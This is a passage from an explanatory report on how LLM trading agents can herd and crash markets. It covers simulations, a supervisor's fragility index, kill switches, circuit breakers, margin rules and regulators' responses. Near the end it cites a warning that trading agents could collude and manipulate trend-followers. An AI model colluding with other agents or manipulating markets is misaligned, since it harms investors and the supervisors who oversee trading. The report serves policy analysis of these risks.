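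Part of the apparent benefit of staging sales could come from recording price falls over only five days. If agents spread a sale over ten days, only half of it happens within any five-day period, so the recorded fall is smaller even if the price ends up as low. Kohli's replays of past crises partly resolve this doubt, because they tracked the largest price fall the agents caused at any time. The three measures together reduced that fall by an average of 62 percent. In the replay of 2020 with agents holding 10 percent of the market, they cut the extra fall from 8.6 to 2.5 percentage points. The margin of error on the second figure is 2.6 points, so the remaining extra fall could be close to zero or about 5 points.

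Kohli also tested 14 variations of the assumptions about price impact, market turnover and the agents' rules, and the combination of measures reduced tail losses by 59 to 70 percent in each. The gain for clients did not hold up across these variations, so the safer conclusion is that the simulation detected no cost to clients from the measures.

All these tests apply a measure to every agent at once. If one platform staged its sales while its competitors sold immediately, its clients would get the later, lower prices, so platforms may not adopt staging voluntarily. Other traders might also notice a sale spread over ten days and sell ahead of it. Kohli's market has no such traders, though it also has none who would notice the low price and buy.

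In Wang and Saxena's simulation, which works in seconds instead of days, spreading orders out also raised the number of agents that the market could tolerate, but large enough groups still crashed it. When 200 agents each split their sale into four orders, the fake headline never caused a crash. With 400 agents, it always did. Giving agents decision cycles of different lengths, between one and ten minutes, reduced crashes among 400 agents from 100 to 13 percent of runs, but 600 agents still crashed the market in 97 percent.

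### A gauge for supervisors

A participation limit needs someone to see the agents' combined orders. Kohli proposes a fragility index, which a supervisor could calculate from that total and from public prices:

index = 10,000 × Y × σ × √q / (1 − g)

Y is the strength of price impact, σ is the market's daily volatility, and q is the standard deviation of the agents' daily net trading as a fraction of market volume. g is the feedback strength, estimated from how prices respond to the agents' orders and how the agents respond to the previous day's prices. If Y is 1, σ is 1 percent, q is 4 percent and g is 0.2, the index is 25.

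Kohli tested the index on the 240 simulated markets, whose features varied at random. Kohli calculated the index from the first half of each market's five years and used it to predict the tail loss in the second half, fitting the relationship on 160 markets and testing it on the other 80. The index had a hold-out R², the share of variation in those 80 markets that a measure explained, of 0.56. The R² was 0.23 for the agents' market share and −0.01 for the concentration of providers, which is no better than guessing the average. The index's typical error was 39 basis points, compared with a median loss of 87.

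The result was also 0.56 without the feedback term. Feedback in Kohli's markets is weak, so the test does not cover a market close to a runaway fall, where the index would matter most.

A more basic limit of the test is that Kohli derived the formula from the same price-impact rule that moves prices in the simulations. A good score therefore shows that a supervisor could estimate the quantities from noisy data, but not that real markets follow the formula. Nobody yet collects the agents' combined order flow, and Kohli says the link between the index and losses would need to be re-estimated once such data exist. EU transaction reports already identify the algorithm behind a trade, which would be a start, but they don't identify the foundation model.

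### Controls outside the model

A language model takes seconds or minutes to reason, and false information can mislead it, so Wang and Saxena also tested controls that do not depend on the model. An automatic freeze blocks new orders from the agents for ten minutes if the price drops unusually fast within a minute. A loss limit stops an agent from trading once it has lost 3 percent of its full position. The table shows the average deepest fall, in percent, with 400 DeepSeek agents.

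| Control | Fake headline | Large sale by someone else | Crash that began elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| No agents in the market | 0.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| Agents without controls | 9.6 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| Second source required | 0.1 | 6.7 | 17.3 |
| Loss limit | 3.6 | 3.3 | 9.2 |
| Automatic freeze | 1.1 | 2.6 | 9.2 |
| US exchanges' pause for single stocks | 8.2 | 6.7 | 12.9 |

The effect of a loss limit depends on what happens when an agent reaches it. When Wang and Saxena replaced the loss limit with a stop-loss, which sells the position at the same 3 percent loss, the price collapsed by more than half in 400 of 450 shocks. Each group's forced sales pushed the next group past its limit. They recommend that a breached limit halt the agent without selling its position, as a kill switch does.

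One objection to halting an agent is that it traps the owner in a falling stock. Wang and Saxena tested this with true bad news that reduced the stock's value by 8 percent. Without controls, the agents' sales drove the price about 10 percent below the new value, and their owners finished 4.2 to 5.9 percentage points behind people who had held the stock. With the freeze and the loss limit, the price ended within 0.1 percent of the new value.

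That reply relies on the simulation's other traders, who know what the stock is worth and always have money to buy it. It would be weaker in a market where buyers had run out of capital. The freeze also stops agents that would have bought when the price fell, and it can start by mistake. In an hour with no shock, it stopped 400 DeepSeek agents an average of 0.6 times and 400 Gemini agents an average of 2.4 times.

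Ordinary trading algorithms already face binding rules of this kind. In the US, Rule 15c3-5 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires brokers with direct access to exchanges to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits. The EU regulation RTS 6 requires firms that trade by algorithm to check orders before sending them and to be able to cancel all unexecuted orders at once. Wang and Saxena examined the released code of seven academic trading agents and found that none enforced a loss or position limit outside the model. They also cite a survey in which 72 percent of US banks lacked kill switches for AI models or procedures for reporting failures.

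Requiring risk controls by law does not guarantee that they work. On 1 August 2012, faulty software at the US broker Knight Capital sent more than 4 million orders in about 45 minutes, and the firm lost over $460 million. SEC Rule 15c3-5, which requires brokers with market access to have such controls, was already in force, and the SEC later fined Knight $12 million for breaking it.

### Pausing the whole market

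Circuit breakers halt trading for everyone, so supervisors do not need to know which orders come from AI. US share trading stops for 15 minutes if the S&P 500 falls 7 percent below the previous day's close, and again at 13 percent. A fall of 20 percent ends trading for the day.

The 7 percent halt came into force four times in March 2020.

| Date | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|
| 9 March | −7.6% |
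| 12 March | −9.5% |
| 16 March | −12.0% |
| 18 March | −5.2% |

Prices did not reach the 13 percent threshold on any of these days. A working group of exchanges and trading firms judged that the halts had worked as intended, but four days are too few to establish that they did. On 12 and 16 March the market fell well below the halt level after it reopened, and nobody can observe how far it would have fallen without a halt.

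China had a much worse experience with the circuit breaker it introduced in January 2016, which halted trading for 15 minutes after a 5 percent fall in the CSI 300 share index and closed the market for the day at 7 percent. On 4 January, the breaker's first day in use, the index reached both thresholds, the second within minutes of reopening. The same happened on 7 January, when trading ended for the day within half an hour of the opening. Regulators suspended the system that night.

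One possible explanation is what economists call the magnet effect. Subrahmanyam showed in 1994 that a circuit breaker can bring selling forward, because traders who fear being locked in sell before the threshold is reached. Their sales then make the halt more likely. The effect should be stronger when the next threshold is close and the consequences of reaching it are severe. After the first halt in China, a further fall of 2 percentage points closed the market for the day. In the US, a further fall of 6 points causes another 15-minute pause. This difference in rules is consistent with the different outcomes, but the two episodes also differed in the news and in the kinds of investors involved.

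AI agents could strengthen the effect, since many could detect in the same second that the threshold is near. Neither simulation can test this, because the simulated agents have no information about the pause.

After the 2010 crash, regulators introduced a separate mechanism for individual US stocks, called Limit Up-Limit Down. For large stocks in normal trading hours, it keeps the price within 5 percent of its average over the previous five minutes and pauses trading if the price stays at that limit for 15 seconds. Wang and Saxena found that the fake headline never triggered a pause in 300 runs with 200 or 400 agents.

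A price limit set 5 percent below a stock's average over the past five minutes falls along with the price. Suppose a stock trades at $100 for a minute, then drops steadily to $92 over the next four. The five-minute average is then $96.80, so the lower limit is $91.96 and the stock is still just above it. A rule meant to catch sudden jumps can therefore miss an 8 percent fall if a crowd of agents takes four minutes to sell.

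### Auctions and steadier margins

Exchanges could also run trading as a series of batch auctions, collecting orders for a fixed time and then carrying them out at a single price. Budish, Cramton and Shim proposed holding such auctions many times a second, mainly to end the race between high-frequency traders. Buyers would need longer intervals to react to a wave of AI selling. Exchanges already open and close the day with auctions, but neither Kohli nor Wang and Saxena tested auctions with AI agents.

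Wang and Saxena's market shows why the length of an auction matters. A sale of 120,000 shares over ten minutes lowered the price by 2.6 percent, while 400 agents selling the same number within one four-minute cycle lowered it by almost 10 percent. An auction lasting a tenth of a second would bring in almost no additional buyers during that fall, and one lasting ten minutes would leave everyone without a current price.

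Steadier margin requirements act on the last link, where the fall forces borrowers to sell. In the earlier example, an investor with $80 of debt and $90 of shares had to sell about $23 of them to meet a margin requirement of 15 percent. If the lender responds to the fall by raising the requirement to 20 percent, the investor has to sell $40, which is 1.7 times as much. Brunnermeier and Pedersen modelled this margin spiral.

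EU rules require clearing houses, which stand between the two sides of a futures trade, to limit sudden margin increases. One permitted method is to charge 25 percent more than the calculated margin in normal times and let that buffer run down in a crisis. If the calculated margin is $100, customers pay $125 and need no extra cash until the calculated figure passes $125. Collecting the buffer in advance addresses lenders' objection that they are unprotected if margin stays low when risk rises, but it also means customers can borrow less in calm periods. Buffers of this kind did not prevent large calls for cash in March 2020, when margin requirements at clearing houses worldwide rose by roughly $300 billion.

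### What carries over to crypto venues

The same coin trades on many exchanges around the clock, and no authority can stop all of them. If one exchange pauses while the price falls elsewhere, its customers' positions keep losing value and the exchange cannot close them. When it reopens, some customers' losses may exceed their collateral, which could lead to more auto-deleveraging. A pause therefore works less well on a crypto exchange than on a stock exchange, unless the crypto exchange also stops liquidations and accepts the resulting losses.

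Halting an agent is also riskier when it trades with borrowed money. Wang and Saxena's agents owned their shares outright, so a halted agent could wait for the price to recover. A halted agent with a leveraged crypto position can't add collateral or reduce the position, so the exchange may liquidate it. A kill switch for such agents would have to block new positions but still let them add collateral.

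Measures that spread out forced sales carry over better. If the Hyperliquid agents' leverage varied between three and seven times, instead of typically being five, their liquidation levels would range from about 14 to 33 percent below the purchase price instead of clustering near 20 percent. Exchanges can also liquidate positions in parts, or take over some of them, as Hyperliquid's backstop vault did in October 2025. A reference price that draws on several exchanges is the equivalent of a second source for news, and would have protected Binance customers whose collateral lost value only on Binance.

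US Rule 15c3-5 applies to brokers, so it does not cover a person who lets a bot control their own wallet. Any limits on such a bot have to come from the trading venue, the blockchain program or the bot's owner.

### What authorities require and propose

The binding rules are older than the concern about AI agents. They apply to all kinds of algorithms, and most require each firm to control its own orders.

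| Measure | Where | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Limits on orders before they reach an exchange (Rule 15c3-5) | US | Binding on brokers |
| Order checks and a kill switch (RTS 6) | EU | Binding on firms that trade by algorithm |
| Market-wide halts and pauses for single stocks | US | Binding on exchanges |
| Limits on sudden margin increases | EU | Binding on clearing houses |
| Practices for responsible AI adoption | Financial Stability Board | Not binding |
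| Market-wide guardrails for AI trading | UK | A question under study |
| Dispersed risk rules, staged orders and a cross-platform limit | None | Academic proposal |

The Financial Stability Board, which coordinates financial authorities across countries but cannot make law, consulted on its AI practices in June 2026. Business Quarter reports that the 12 practices cover management oversight, model governance, testing and incident handling. They would help a firm find faults in its own agents, but a firm whose agents all work properly could follow every practice and still sell at the same moment as its competitors.

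Breeden addressed that gap in the June 2026 speech on AI agents, asking whether markets need guardrails similar to circuit breakers or kill switches, which would limit or stop trading across the market if faulty AI models caused a meltdown. Breeden also asked whether agents' objectives could take account of public policy, and thought it unrealistic to expect a person to approve every action an agent takes. Breeden announced no new rules in the speech.

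In Project Logos, the Bank of England, Germany's Bundesbank and the innovation arm of the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, are studying which features of an LLM agent's design lead to herding. The agents manage portfolios in a simulated market. Breeden said the work could also test possible remedies. The simulation could close one gap in the existing evidence, since Kohli's agents follow formulas and Wang and Saxena's trade a single stock.

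Jonathan Hall of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee returned to the subject on 11 November 2026 in *Principals and Agents*, a speech listed by the Bank. According to Jakubowski, Hall warned that trading agents could threaten liquidity, collude and amplify volatility. Collusion would need different remedies from those for agents reacting alike to the same signals. Staging orders, for example, would not stop agents that have learned to manipulate trend-followers.

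Two weeks later, the Bank of England's *Financial Stability Report* (2026) said that recent incidents had shown how hard it is to control both individual agents and groups of them. Its example of selling that had already moved a market was hedge funds cutting their borrowed positions, which had contributed to a rise in French government bond yields. Business Quarter reports that the committee wants safeguards to develop as firms give agents more authority, and that firms will need to establish which system started a transaction, for whom and with what permission. Records of this would also let a supervisor add up the agents' orders.

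According to Insurance Journal, members of the UK parliament's Treasury Committee accused the authorities of a "wait-and-see" approach, and the Bank of England rejected the accusation. The Bank's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026) lists greater use of AI in financial markets as one of four areas that the Financial Policy Committee monitors, and presents this monitoring as a way to ensure any intervention is proportionate.

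Scientific advisers to the European Systemic Risk Board, which watches for risks to the EU's financial system as a whole, published proposals in December 2025 that included stronger circuit breakers and requirements that AI providers and users bear some of the risk. The board can issue warnings and recommendations but cannot make rules for firms.

US authorities have no rule aimed at correlated AI trading. In June 2026, Democrats on the House Financial Services Committee sent the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, 13 questions about correlated decisions and herding by AI agents at registered brokers, as Wang and Saxena note. SEC Rule 15c3-5 would stop an order that exceeded one broker's limits, but not 400 customers' agents each selling 300 shares, because each of those orders is small and within the rules.
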